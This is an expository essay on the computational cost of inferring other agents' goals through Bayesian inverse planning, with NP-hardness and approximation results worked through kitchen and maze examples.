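# Approximating intractable inference about other agents' goals

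## What is it to infer another agent's goals, and what does it cost?

Goal inference is working out which goals, and where necessary which beliefs, best explain an agent's actions. People do this all day, as when a driver judges whether a pedestrian slowing down at the kerb means to cross. Psychologists study the ability as part of "theory of mind", the attribution of mental states to others, and computer scientists have worked on it for decades under the name of plan recognition. Software that helps a person needs some version of it, and so does a person who has to judge an AI system's goals from its behaviour.

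To infer another agent's goal, an observer starts from the agent's actions and looks for a goal that would have made them sensible. This is the reverse of planning, which looks for actions that will reach a given goal. The observer relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the principle of rationality, the assumption that agents tend to choose the actions that get them what they want most efficiently, given what they believe. More than one goal will usually make the same actions sensible, so the observer needs a way to weigh the candidates.

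### Inverse planning

Bayes' rule supplies the weighing. The observer begins with a prior, which is a probability for each candidate goal before anything has happened. A model of how the agent plans then gives the probability of the observed actions under each goal. Multiplying the two gives the posterior, the probability of each goal once the actions are in:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

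The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". In this method, called inverse planning, the observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate and divides each result by their total, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The planning model in the middle has to turn a goal into probabilities of actions. The usual choice is the rule that Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, set out as follows:

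P(action | goal, situation) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here the value of an action is how well it positions the agent to reach the goal, minus a penalty for taking the action. When the rationality parameter β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of the best action approaches 1. The rule allows for mistakes because otherwise a single slip or detour would have probability zero under the agent's true goal, and the observer would rule out that goal permanently.

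We can work through a small case by hand. A woman comes into her kitchen wanting either tea with milk or a bowl of cereal. She has tea on most mornings, so the prior is 0.7 for tea and 0.3 for cereal. Filling the kettle takes one minute, boiling it three, pouring one, and fetching the milk one. Fetching a bowl and the cereal box takes one minute in total. The value of an action is minus the number of minutes until she has what she wants, assuming she wastes no time afterwards, and β is 1.

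She goes to the fridge for the milk. If she wants tea, this is slightly inefficient, because she could have fetched the milk while the kettle boiled. Going to the fridge first takes six minutes and starting the kettle first takes five, so under the rule she goes to the fridge first with probability exp(−6) / (exp(−5) + exp(−6)), or about 0.27. If she wants cereal, she doesn't need the kettle, so going to the fridge first takes two minutes, starting the kettle first takes three, and the probability of fridge first is about 0.73. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.7 × 0.27 = 0.19 for tea and 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.22 for cereal. Dividing each by their total gives 0.46 and 0.54, so this one step has lowered the probability of tea from 0.7 to 0.46.

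Now she takes down a bowl and the cereal box. This again adds a minute if she wants tea (six instead of five) and saves a minute if she wants cereal (one instead of two), so the likelihoods are again 0.27 and 0.73. The posterior becomes 0.24 for tea and 0.76 for cereal.

The observer still assigns tea a probability of about one in four, because a model agent with β = 1 wastes a minute fairly often. With β = 2, the same two steps would have raised the probability of cereal to 0.96. With β = 0, it would have stayed at 0.3 whatever steps she took. A wrong β therefore makes the observer either too confident or too slow to learn.

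### Do people reason like this?

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested how well the formula describes human judgement. They showed volunteers short animations of a dot, introduced as an intelligent alien, moving through a maze on a grid. In the first experiment, the grid measured 17 squares by 9 and contained three goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that was either solid or had a gap in it. Each of the 99 clips paused partway along the path, and sixteen people rated how likely each goal was.

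When the dot went round a solid wall, viewers judged goals A and B about equally likely, since the shortest route to either went that way. When the wall had a gap and the dot still went round, viewers judged B less likely early on, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. Inverse planning yields the same inference, because it assigns a low probability to a long route when a shorter one leads to the same goal.

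In the second experiment, 16 people saw the whole path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw up to four complete paths by one alien and judged which of two routes it would take from a new starting point. Repeated detours through the same unmarked spot from different starting points should suggest that the alien intends to stop there on the way.

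Baker and colleagues compared three versions of inverse planning that differ in what the observer assumes about goals. In M1 the agent has one fixed goal. In M2 it may change its goal at each step with a certain probability. In M3 it may have a subgoal to visit first. They compared these with a heuristic, H, that requires almost no reasoning: the agent's goal is probably whatever it last moved towards. The table gives the correlation of each with people's average ratings, corrected for overfitting.

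| Assumption about the goal | Experiment 1 (goal now) | Experiment 2 (goal earlier) | Experiment 3 (next route) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1: one fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2: goal may change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3: possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H: last movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best figures are very high for psychology, but the heuristic's 0.96 in the first experiment should temper any enthusiasm. On most clips a viewer who simply looked at which way the dot was heading would have given much the same answers. The difference lies in a few clips where the latest steps pointed at A and B alike and only the earlier route told them apart. There people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as all three versions of inverse planning would have it, while H rated the two nearly equal. The third experiment is the stronger evidence, since the heuristic falls far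 behind. (For that experiment the researchers had to extend M2 and H, neither of which naturally carries a goal over to a new path.)

However, M2 fits best in the first two experiments and M3 in the third, and one could object that if a theory allows a choice of priors, one of them will always fit. Baker and colleagues have a partial answer. They calculated how well each version explained the paths on the screen, without using people's ratings, and in every experiment the version that best explained the paths also best matched people's ratings. Perhaps viewers pick up the kind of goal that suits what they have been watching. That guess is reasonable, though the researchers had drawn the paths themselves. They also say that some of their models' assumptions, such as how the agent counts costs, still need testing.

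The limits of the mazes matter more here than how well the model fits people's answers. The agent sees the whole maze, so its beliefs match the facts. The goals in the first two experiments are three letters on the screen, and the grid has 153 squares. A computer does this calculation almost instantly, so the result shows that people's answers resemble those of inverse planning on problems where it takes little computation.

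### Where the cost comes in

The formula needs a term for every candidate goal, and there are many more candidates outside a maze because people often want several things at once. van Rooij, Kwisthout and colleagues, in *Intentional communication*, give the example of a man who breaks off tying his shoelaces to scratch his chin. This is inefficient if he only wants to tie his laces, but sensible if he also wants to get rid of an itch. The observer therefore has to weigh combinations of goals. Ten goals that a person may or may not have give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give over a billion.

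The observer must also solve the agent's planning problem for each of those combinations, because the probability of an action under a goal depends on how good every available action would be for someone with that goal. The standard method, dynamic programming, assigns a value to every possible state of the world. This is easy for 153 squares, but a kitchen with twenty objects, each either put away or left out, has more than a million states.

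An observer may also have to infer what the agent believes. If the woman doesn't know that the milk has run out, her trip to the fridge makes sense only given that mistake, so an observer who allows for mistakes has to consider pairs of goals and beliefs. Planning also gets harder, because someone unsure of the facts must plan for what she may find out on the way. Baker and colleagues point out that optimal planning of this kind is itself intractable, meaning that no known method can do it in a reasonable time as the problem grows. They left beliefs out of their experiments partly for that reason.

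Inference is hardest when the agent also has beliefs about the observer. For example, a driver who flashes his lights at an oncoming car wants to be understood. In the model of van Rooij and colleagues, such a sender chooses actions by working out what a receiver would conclude from them, and he may have to do this again for each sequence of actions he considers. A complete goal inference is then only one step in his planning. If the receiver takes this into account, she has to infer the goals of a sender who is already predicting her inferences.

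### How computer scientists measure cost

Complexity theory studies how a method's running time grows with the size of its input, usually written n. Polynomial time grows like n², n³ or some other fixed power of n. Exponential time grows like 2ⁿ, for example, where each additional item doubles the work. The two can be similar for small inputs, but exponential time soon becomes far longer. Van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science’s blessing*, considers a machine that performs a thousand steps a second. A job of 2ⁿ steps would take it 12 days at n = 30 and 35 millennia at n = 50. A job of n² steps would take the same machine two and a half seconds at n = 50. Faster hardware helps little with the exponential job, since a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more items in the same time.

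Nobody has proved that the problems discussed here have no fast method. Researchers can show instead that a problem is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. Suppose a host wants to pick twenty guests from a long list so that all twenty know one another. Checking a proposed twenty takes 190 questions, one for each pair. Finding them may mean going through an enormous number of possible groups, and nobody knows a method that always avoids this. To prove that a new problem is NP-hard, a researcher gives a quick recipe for rewriting a known hard problem, such as the host's, as a case of the new one. A fast method for the new problem would then also solve the old one, along with thousands of others for which people have sought a fast method for decades without success. Most computer scientists conclude that no such method exists,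 though this remains a conjecture.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If the conjecture that P ≠ NP holds, every method that always gives the right answer will be slow on infinitely many inputs, but it may be quick on all the others. Everyday inputs may well be among the easy ones. A hardness result is therefore a reason to ask what the hard inputs have in common.

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for some feature of its input, k, if some method solves it in time that may grow very fast with k but grows only polynomially with the rest of the input. Such a method can be practical on large inputs as long as k is small. For example, a method that takes 2ᵏ × n² steps, where n is the size of the rest of the input, needs 32 million steps when k = 5 and n = 1,000, which a modern computer can handle easily. If the exponential part were 2ⁿ instead, the number of steps would have over 300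 digits.

To apply both ideas to inverse planning, van Rooij and colleagues define goal inference as a problem with a specific input and output. The input is a network of probabilities linking goals, actions and states of the world over time, plus the observed actions and states. The output is the single most probable combination of goals, not the full posterior. This problem is NP-hard in general, but it becomes tractable when there are few candidate goals, as there were in the mazes.

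### Three ways to fail

An observer can misjudge the goals of the woman in the kitchen for different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

Even with a sound model and plenty of evidence, the observer may take too long to compute the answer. With thirty possible errands and uncertainty about the agent's beliefs, the sum has too many terms to add up in time. This is the failure that complexity theory describes. More computing power helps a little, but a good approximation or a shorter list of candidate goals may help a lot.

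The data may also fail to determine the answer, however much computation is available. Baker and colleagues note that infinitely many goals fit any observed behaviour, and that a goal with enough subgoals can be made to fit it as closely as one likes. The conclusion then depends on the observer's prior. In some cases even unlimited data of the same kind will not help, a problem known as a lack of identifiability. For example, doubling the value of every action and halving β in the choice rule leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so no amount of observation can distinguish a person who cares a great deal but chooses sloppily from one who cares half as much and chooses carefully.

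Finally, the assumed model of the agent may be wrong, which statisticians call misspecification. Suppose the woman believes that the kettle is broken and is getting out the cereal as a second choice. An observer who assumes she knows the kettle works will conclude that she prefers cereal this morning. The observer's calculation is exact, but more mornings like this one will only make the observer surer of the wrong answer. The mazes include a milder case, M1, which assumes that the goal never changes. When the dot turned off towards another letter, M1 could account for the turn only as noise, so it fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, a lower estimate of the agent's competence than the 2.0 that M2 needed.

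## Why is exact goal inference infeasible in general?

Inferring the agent's goal was easy in the maze experiments because all three versions of inverse planning assume that the agent pursues one goal at a time. Blokpoel (2010), in *How Action Understanding can be Rational, Bayesian and Tractable*, proved that a computer can solve all three in polynomial time. He then changed that assumption to let the agent have several goals at once.

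In one example, a mother hears her son's stomach rumble. The boy goes to the kitchen, finds a sour apple, rejects it, then finds a candy bar and eats it. She concludes that he is hungry and also wants something sweet. A parent makes such inferences easily, but once the model allows for combined goals like these, finding the most probable ones becomes NP-hard. In *A computational-level explanation of the speed of goal inference*, Blokpoel, Wareham and colleagues (2013) later identified restrictions that make the problem tractable.

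### Inverse planning as a network

Like van Rooij and colleagues, both works define the problem as a search for the most probable goals in a Bayesian network of goals, actions and states. Arrows run from the goals and the current state to the action, and from the current state and the action to the next state. Each variable has a table that gives the probability of its values for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

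The boy has two goal variables. His hunger may be big, medium or little, and he may or may not want something sweet, which makes six combinations. In Blokpoel's illustration, the probability is 0.6 that he has little hunger and wants something sweet, and 0.3 that he has big hunger and does not want something sweet. Two other combinations share the remaining 0.1.

The input includes the tables, which already give the probability of each action under each combination of goals. The hardness proved here is therefore in addition to the computation needed for planning.

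The running time depends heavily on the network's treewidth, a measure of how tangled its arrows are. Treewidth is low when the variables form small clusters with few links between them, and high when links run all over the network. Kwisthout's (2011) survey, *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks*, describes a method whose running time is exponential only in the treewidth, as long as no variable has many values. Blokpoel found that the treewidths of M1, M2 and M3 are at most 3, 4 and 5, however long the observed path is. When several goals influence the same actions, each additional goal can raise the treewidth, and there is no fixed upper limit.

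Kwisthout regards it as cheating to get round this by treating every combination of goals as one value of a single, very large goal. Thirty yes/no goals would become one goal with over a billion values, and its probability table would need an entry for each. The method would run in polynomial time relative to the size of the table, but only because the table would be exponentially large in the number of goals.

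### A logical formula in the kitchen

Blokpoel proves that the problem is NP-hard by starting from satisfiability, another famous hard problem. The task in satisfiability is to find out whether a logical formula can be made true by setting each of its variables to true or false. Blokpoel turns each variable into a goal that the agent either has or lacks. Each clause (a part of the formula that has to be true) becomes an action, which the agent is certain to take if the clause is true and certain not to take otherwise.

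A very small formula shows how this works:

(T or C) and (not T or Q) and (not Q)

Suppose T means the woman in the kitchen wants tea, C that she wants cereal, and Q that she wants to keep quiet because someone is asleep. The observer sees three actions. She opens the fridge, which she does if she wants tea or cereal. She leaves the kettle off, which she does if she doesn't want tea or wants to keep quiet. She turns on the radio, which she does unless she wants to keep quiet. The table lists what she would do under each combination of goals.

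| What she wants | Opens the fridge? | Leaves the kettle off? | Turns on the radio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | yes | yes |
| Quiet | no | yes | no |
| Cereal | yes | yes | yes |
| Cereal and quiet | yes | yes | no |
| Tea | yes | no | yes |
| Tea and quiet | yes | yes | no |
| Tea and cereal | yes | no | yes |
| Tea, cereal and quiet | yes | yes | no |

Only the third row has a yes in every column. If each goal has a prior of one half, every row starts with a probability of 1/8. The actions multiply this by 1 in the third row and by 0 in all the others, so the posterior probability that she wants only cereal is 1. This is also the one setting that makes the formula true. (Blokpoel's proof gives every setting that fits a probability of 1, which is correct only when there is just one. Kwisthout's version divides the probability equally among them, and the conclusion is the same.)

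Suppose someone had a fast method for finding the most probable goals. They could quickly translate any formula into goals and actions, run the method, and check whether the goals it returned would produce every observed action. If so, the formula can be true. If not, no combination of goals would produce every action, since any that did would have been more probable. So they would also have a fast method for satisfiability. Formulas with at most two variables per clause, like the one above, are easy to solve, but the problem becomes hard when clauses may have three, as they do in Blokpoel's proof.

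The observer in this example sees everything the woman does, knows exactly how she would act on any combination of goals, and has to answer only yes/no questions. Noise and hidden information would make the inference harder, but it is NP-hard even without them because each action constrains several goals jointly, so the observer can't infer each goal separately.

### Which restrictions help

Blokpoel and colleagues considered five features of the problem. In the candy-bar example, these are three observed actions (search, search, eat), two goal variables, at most two options per action, at most three values per goal, and 1 − p = 0.4, where p is the probability of the best explanation. The table gives their results as reported in *Mindshaping the world can make mindreading tractable* (Zeppi and Blokpoel, 2017).

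| What stays small | Is goal inference tractable? |
|---|---|
| Observed actions, options per action and number of goals | No |
| Observed actions, options per action and values per goal | No |
| Number of goals and values per goal | Yes |
| 1 − p and values per goal | Yes |
| 1 − p alone | No result known |

If the problem is intractable under several limits together, it is also intractable under any selection from them, and if two limits make it tractable, it stays tractable when more are added. The first four rows therefore show whether the problem is tractable for 24 of the 32 possible selections from the five features. The eight that remain open all limit 1 − p but not the values per goal.

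Exact inference is feasible when there are few goals and each has few possible values, because the observer can list all the combinations. Four goals with three values each give 81 combinations, but four goals with a thousand values each give a trillion, so having few goals isn't enough by itself. Blokpoel concluded in 2010 that it was enough, but his argument relied on the treewidth method, which is fast only when variables have few values.

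The "no" for observed actions may be more surprising, but watching for longer doesn't necessarily help, because somebody could pad out any hard case with actions unrelated to the goals. Watching for a shorter time doesn't make the calculation easy either. Blokpoel points out that a single action can depend on all the goals at once and so encode a whole formula, although the rule linking the action to the goals then has to be written compactly, because a full table would be exponentially large. Limiting the options per action doesn't help because the kitchen construction needs only two, doing something or not doing it.

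A small 1 − p may not make the search fast if p is a posterior probability, as in Blokpoel's illustration of the result. In that case, 1 − p is small when the actions leave little doubt about the goals. In the kitchen formula, the actions leave no doubt. If that were enough to make the search fast, there would be a fast method for every formula with exactly one solution, and nobody knows of one.

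The algorithm behind the result, which Kwisthout credits to Bodlaender and colleagues, depends on a joint probability instead: the probability that the agent has these goals and that the observed events also happen. In the kitchen formula this is only 1/8. The running time grows in proportion to

n × 2^(log q / log(1 − q))

where n is the number of variables and q is a joint probability that the best explanation is known to exceed. When q is 0.5, the factor after n is 2. When q is 0.1 it is nearly 4 million, and when q is 0.01 it has 138 digits.

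The joint probability also tends to fall as the observer sees more. If every action has a probability of 0.73 under the true goals, as the sensible steps did in the breakfast example, ten actions have a joint probability of about 0.04 before multiplying by the prior. So the guarantee is useful for short scenes in which the agent acts as expected, but it soon becomes useless as scenes get longer.

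An observer often needs to know more than the single most probable combination. Someone deciding whether to boil water needs to know how likely it is that the woman wants tea, whatever else she may want, which requires adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that include tea. Kwisthout classifies deciding whether such a total exceeds a given threshold as one of the hardest problems in a class called PP. A typical problem in this class is to decide whether more than half of all possible settings of a formula's variables make it true. One such setting is enough to show that the formula can be true, but it is very little evidence about whether most settings work. Computer scientists believe that PP contains harder problems than satisfiability.

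When the agent's beliefs are unknown, the observer faces both difficulties at once. To find the most probable goals, she must search through the combinations of goals and, for each one, sum over the beliefs the agent might have. Neither a low treewidth nor a highly probable answer is enough on its own to make this tractable. The methods Kwisthout describes need a highly probable answer together with either a low treewidth or few variables that are neither observed nor asked about.

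### How do people manage?

People infer several goals at once, usually within moments. Gigerenzer and colleagues, whom Blokpoel quotes, conclude that an NP-hard model can't describe how people think, so they reject both exact and approximate inference in Bayesian networks. Blokpoel replies that only the unrestricted model is NP-hard, and looks for features of everyday situations that would make the calculation easy. Van Rooij and colleagues take the same approach to communication, treating any restriction that makes their model tractable as a possible explanation for people's speed.

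Blokpoel therefore predicts that people will infer goals quickly when the agent has only a few goals, or when one combination of goals is far more probable than the rest. When neither condition holds, they should become slow or make mistakes. If people were quick and accurate even then, he says, either the Bayesian model would be wrong or some other restriction would apply. The second possibility weakens the test, because a defender of the model can always look for another restriction. Still, the prediction is more specific than the claim that people somehow approximate Bayes' rule.

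According to the "mindshaping" hypothesis, which Mameli proposed and Zawidzki developed, the cultural processes of imitation, teaching and norm enforcement make people more alike and therefore easier to understand. Zawidzki claims that this is what makes mind-reading tractable. Zeppi and Blokpoel test the claim by asking which of the five features each process would keep small.

They suggest that social practices may keep four of the five parameters small. Rituals may limit the number of actions an observer sees, though only in the situations they govern. When a community keeps passing on the same behaviours, people have fewer options for each action. Habits and social codes may lead people to pursue fewer goals at a time. Teaching and norms can make the intention behind a behaviour clearer, which would lower 1 − p.

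No known cultural process, however, limits the number of values per goal. Having most intentions in common doesn't limit it either, because a shared set of intentions can still be enormous. Both tractability results require few values per goal, so even all the known processes together don't guarantee tractability.

Zeppi and Blokpoel suggest that there may be a cultural process that nobody has yet identified, or a mental process that picks out the relevant intentions before inference begins. The mental process would have to solve what philosophers call the relevance problem, which is how to tell which facts matter in a situation without checking them all. This problem is notoriously hard, and solving it may be no easier than the original inference problem.

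The gap is real, but Zeppi and Blokpoel overstate it when they call a limit on values per goal necessary. They prove that such a limit is enough in two pairings, but not that every tractable case needs one, and they acknowledge in a footnote that there is no result for 1 − p alone.

The number of goals also depends on how one describes them. A destination with 1,024 possible values contains as much information as ten yes/no goals, so an observer can always reduce the number of values per goal by increasing the number of goals. Either way, the observer has 1,024 possibilities to check. A culture that wanted to make its members' goals easier to infer in this way would have to keep the total number of combinations small. Getting people to pursue fewer goals at a time would achieve that only if each goal had few possible values.

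### When recovering preferences is easy

Some problems that closely resemble goal inference have fast methods. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) looked for a reward function, which gives each state of the world a number for how good it is to be there. In their simplest case, the observer knows the agent's whole policy (what it would do in every state), assumes that the policy is optimal, and has to find rewards that would make it so.

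An optimal policy must lead, from every state, to prospects at least as good as those of any other action. Lecture slides by Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, express this as

P₁V ≥ PₐV for every other action a

P₁ contains the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the policy, Pₐ contains the same probabilities under action a, and V is the value of each state to an agent that follows the policy. These values depend on the rewards R through the equation V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The observer knows P₁, Pₐ and γ, so each condition requires a weighted sum of the unknown rewards to be at least zero. A maze with 153 squares and four possible moves from each gives 459 conditions on 153 unknowns. Linear programming, a standard method for problems of this form, solves them in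 polynomial time.

Too many rewards satisfy the conditions. Suppose a man always chooses tea when he could have cereal or toast. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 would explain this, and so would 1, 0.9 and 0.9. Zero for everything would also work, because every choice would then be optimal. Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This requires capping the rewards, since multiplying them would otherwise widen the margin without limit (Brown University course slides, 2024). These rules pick out a convenient answer, but they don't guarantee that it is what the agent cares about.

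The time required is also polynomial only in the number of states, which doubles with every object added to a kitchen.

Something similar holds for games in the economist's sense, where each person's result depends on what the others do. For example, two drivers approaching a junction may both care about delay and crash risk, but to different degrees. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes each player's utility as a weighted sum of known features like these. The observer looks for weights under which the observed behaviour is an equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only their own behaviour.

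In *Inverse Game Theory* (2015), Kuleshov and Schrijvers showed that inferring players' goals can be done quickly when the observer knows the structure of the game. The problem becomes NP-hard when the observer must also infer the structure, such as which players affect one another. Ten players form 45 pairs, and if each pair may or may not be connected, there are about 35 trillion possible structures. The problem is easy for any one structure, but no known method of finding the right structure always avoids a long search.

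Perfectly rational agents can also be harder to learn about than imperfect ones. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (2022) studies games in which one player moves first and another responds, and gives a provably efficient method for learning about the second player when that player is only boundedly rational. Earlier work had found similar problems intractable, in either computation or the amount of data needed, when the players are perfectly rational. A likely reason is that a player who sometimes takes the second-best option, and does so more often when it is nearly as good, reveals how close the options are as well as which is best, while one who always takes the best option reveals only the latter.

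In *The Computational Complexity of Rationalizing Behavior* (2010), Apesteguia and Ballester found a similar boundary between easy and hard cases for ordinary choices. If a person chooses consistently from every possible menu, it is easy to construct a ranking that explains the choices. But suppose a man chooses coffee over tea, then chooses tea when cocoa is also available. No single strict ranking fits both choices, though two rankings do, one for each choice. To explain many such choices with as few rankings as possible, an observer has to sort them into groups that each fit one ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester proved that this problem is intractable in general.

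In the problems with fast methods, the unknowns are numbers that can vary smoothly, and any numbers that meet the conditions will do. If two sets of rewards both explain a policy, their average does too, so an algorithm can move steadily towards a solution. This doesn't work for goals that an agent either has or lacks. There is nothing halfway between "tea and quiet" and "cereal", and changing one goal to explain one action may leave another unexplained. The same difficulty arises when an observer has to decide who affects whom in a game, or which choices belong to which ranking. Discrete unknowns can still be manageable when there are few combinations or when the network has low treewidth, as in the mazes.

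### What a worst-case result leaves open

An observer can work out what the woman in the kitchen wants without listing all eight combinations. The radio is on, so she doesn't want quiet. That means quiet can't be why she left the kettle off, so she can't want tea, and she must have opened the fridge because she wants cereal. Programs called SAT solvers chain together steps like these, and they routinely solve formulas with many thousands of variables from chip design checks. They do badly on formulas where such chains soon run out, because they then have to guess and backtrack repeatedly.

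We can't learn from a complexity proof which kind of formula everyday behaviour resembles. In Blokpoel's construction, any three goals can affect any action, however unrelated they are, and the goals determine with certainty whether the agent takes it. Most of what people do in a kitchen depends on a few closely related goals, which should make those goals easier to infer. But a person running several errands may choose a route that makes sense only given all of them.

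Kwisthout reports that if P ≠ NP, no fast method can always find an explanation whose probability is within a fixed factor of the best explanation's, however large that factor is. A fast method that usually finds the right goals may still exist.

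## Does settling for an approximate answer remove the difficulty?

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011) that an intractable problem doesn't generally become tractable when we settle for an approximate answer. They were replying to a common defense of psychological models that describe thinking as Bayesian inference. When critics object that these models are intractable, their proponents often say that the mind only approximates the calculation. A driver, for example, doesn't need the exact probability that a pedestrian means to cross. Kwisthout and his colleagues agree that people probably use quick and inexact methods, but they deny that inexactness alone explains the speed.

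Their case rests on three theorems about finding the most probable explanation for some observations, which here means the most probable combination of goals. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (Shimony, 1994) proves that this problem is NP-hard. Abdelbar and Hedetniemi proved in 1998 that getting close to the maximum probability is also NP-hard, even if every variable is a yes/no variable with at most three arrows pointing to it. The third theorem is that finding an explanation whose posterior probability is at least q is NP-hard for any q between 0 and 1, so an observer who would accept any explanation with at least a 1% chance of being right still faces an NP-hard problem in general.

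The logical formula in the kitchen example shows why accepting an approximate answer doesn't help. Only one combination of goals fits all three actions, and the others have a probability of 0. Even an observer who would accept an answer a million times less probable than the best one has to find that combination.

### Four meanings of "approximate"

Kwisthout (2015), in *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks*, considers several kinds of approximate answer: those with nearly the highest probability, those that resemble the best explanation in content, those that rank among the best few, and those that are likely to be the best but may be completely wrong.

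These can differ even in a small example. Suppose the woman takes out the milk and the observer arrives at the following posterior, in which each of the five combinations in the last row has a probability of at most 0.05.

| What she wants | Posterior | Goals in common with the best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Tea and quiet | 0.41 | 3 of 3 |
| Cereal | 0.40 | 0 of 3 |
| Tea, cereal and quiet | 0.02 | 2 of 3 |
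| The other five combinations | 0.17 in total | varies |

The second-ranked explanation, "cereal", is almost as probable as the best one, but if she wants tea and quiet, it is wrong about the tea, the cereal and the quiet. A helper who acted on it would put away the kettle and turn on the radio. "Tea, cereal and quiet" is right about two of the three goals but has only a twentieth of the probability. Even the best explanation is more likely to be wrong than right, so a sensible helper would look at the whole posterior before turning on the radio.

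Kwisthout shows that all four kinds of approximation are intractable in general. For resemblance in content, he cites his own earlier proof that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can work out the value of even one variable in the most probable explanation. This is consistent with the fact that someone who flips a coin for each of thirty yes/no goals will almost certainly get some of them right, because they won't know which ones.

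The proof for rank adds irrelevant goals. Suppose the woman also has three other possible goals, each with a prior of one half and no effect on anything she does in the kitchen. Every explanation now splits into eight equally probable versions, and the eight versions of the best explanation take the top eight places. An observer who finds any of the top eight has therefore found the best answer about tea, cereal and quiet. Adding more such goals extends the argument to the top hundred or the top million, so it is NP-hard to find one of the m best explanations for any fixed m.

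Accepting answers that are only likely to be right probably doesn't remove the difficulty either, even though many fast algorithms use randomness. Suppose a method answers a yes/no question correctly with probability 0.6, independently each time. We can run it about 230 times, take the majority answer and be right 99% of the time. If it is correct with probability 0.501, this takes about 2.3 million runs. If its advantage over a coin flip shrinks exponentially as the problem grows, the number of runs needed grows exponentially. A fast method that kept a useful advantage on every input could therefore be repeated to solve NP-hard problems with near certainty, which computer scientists think is about as unlikely as P = NP.

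Exact inference is feasible when the network has low treewidth. Kwisthout concludes that general-purpose approximation methods also need low treewidth if their answers must be close to the exact one in probability, content or rank. This conclusion assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability takes exponential time, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. But if an answer only has to be probably right, he proves that a computer can quickly determine whether a single yes/no variable is more likely true than false, even at high treewidth, as long as the probability isn't too close to one half, the variable influences nothing else and there are no observations.

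### What random sampling can do

The method behind that result is forward sampling, which Henrion introduced in 1986. The computer follows the arrows through the network and draws a value for each variable from its table. In the kitchen example, it would draw a set of goals from the prior, draw the woman's actions given those goals, and then repeat the process for a new morning. The fraction of simulated mornings on which she opens the fridge estimates the probability that she opens it.

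By a standard bound, the chance that an estimate from N samples is off by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2ε²N). If we want this chance to be no more than δ, we can set the two equal and solve for N:

N = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

To be within 0.05 with 99% confidence, we set ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 and get about 1,060 samples. The size of the network doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that a poll of a thousand people is about as accurate for a large country as for a small one. The time needed to draw each sample grows only in proportion to the network's size. Each additional decimal place of accuracy, however, multiplies the number of samples by a hundred.

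Goal inference, however, requires a conditional probability, such as the probability that she wants tea given what she has done. The simplest way to adapt the method is rejection sampling, which discards every simulated morning that doesn't match the observations. If the observed actions have a probability of one in a million, keeping 1,060 samples takes about a billion simulations. Observations this improbable are ordinary, since any particular sequence of twenty steps has about that probability if the agent has two equally likely options at each step. After forty steps, the observer would need about a thousand trillion simulations to keep as many samples. Each new action gives the observer information about the agent's goals but also makes the calculation slower.

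Kwisthout's *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) classifies this problem as tractable when neither the error ε nor the probability of the observations is too small. Bodlaender and colleagues' exact method has a similar limitation.

A cleverer sampler, such as a particle filter, wastes less work by concentrating on the hypotheses that have fitted the observations so far. But Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can estimate conditional probabilities to within any fixed ε below one half in every network. Always answering "0.5" already guarantees an error of at most one half, so the theorem rules out any fixed improvement on that guarantee. It holds even if there is only one observation and no variable has more than three arrows pointing to it.

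An example shows why even an approximate answer can be hard to compute. A lock with a hundred switches opens for any setting that meets a long list of conditions, and nobody knows whether such a setting exists. Each night either a thief or an electrician comes, with equal probability. The thief tries one setting at random. The electrician has a 1 in 2²⁰⁰ chance of short-circuiting the lock, which would also open it. One morning, the lock is open. If even one setting works, the thief had at least a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of opening it and is overwhelmingly likely to be responsible. If no setting works, the electrician must have opened it. The probability that it was the thief is therefore either 0 or almost exactly 1, so an estimate that is off by less than one half would be enough to tell whether the conditions can all be met, which is the satisfiability problem.

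### When sampling comes with a guarantee

The example depends on the electrician's chance being tiny. Dagum and Luby (1997) point out in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference* that the hardness result for a single observation applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. They then give a sampling algorithm that is efficient when there are few observations and the tables contain no extreme probabilities.

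As Kwisthout explains it, their measure of extremeness, B, is the highest ratio of the largest to the smallest probability in a variable's table. Only the observed variables and those the observer asks about need low ratios.

In inverse planning, the ratio depends on β. If the woman can choose between two steps and one takes her a minute longer, the choice rule makes the faster step e^β times as likely. This ratio is 2.7 when β is 1, 7.4 when β is 2, and about 22,000 when β is 10. So this guarantee is better for agents who choose a little sloppily than for agents who almost always choose the best action.

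The algorithm also guarantees relative accuracy, meaning that the estimate is within a chosen factor of the true probability. This is more demanding than a fixed margin of error. A margin of 0.05 is enough to decide whether to boil water, but it is too coarse to distinguish a goal with a probability of one in a thousand from one with a probability of one in a million. Simple sampling is poor at this because rarer events take more samples to observe even once. Dagum and Chavez (1993), in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, warn that the number of samples can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

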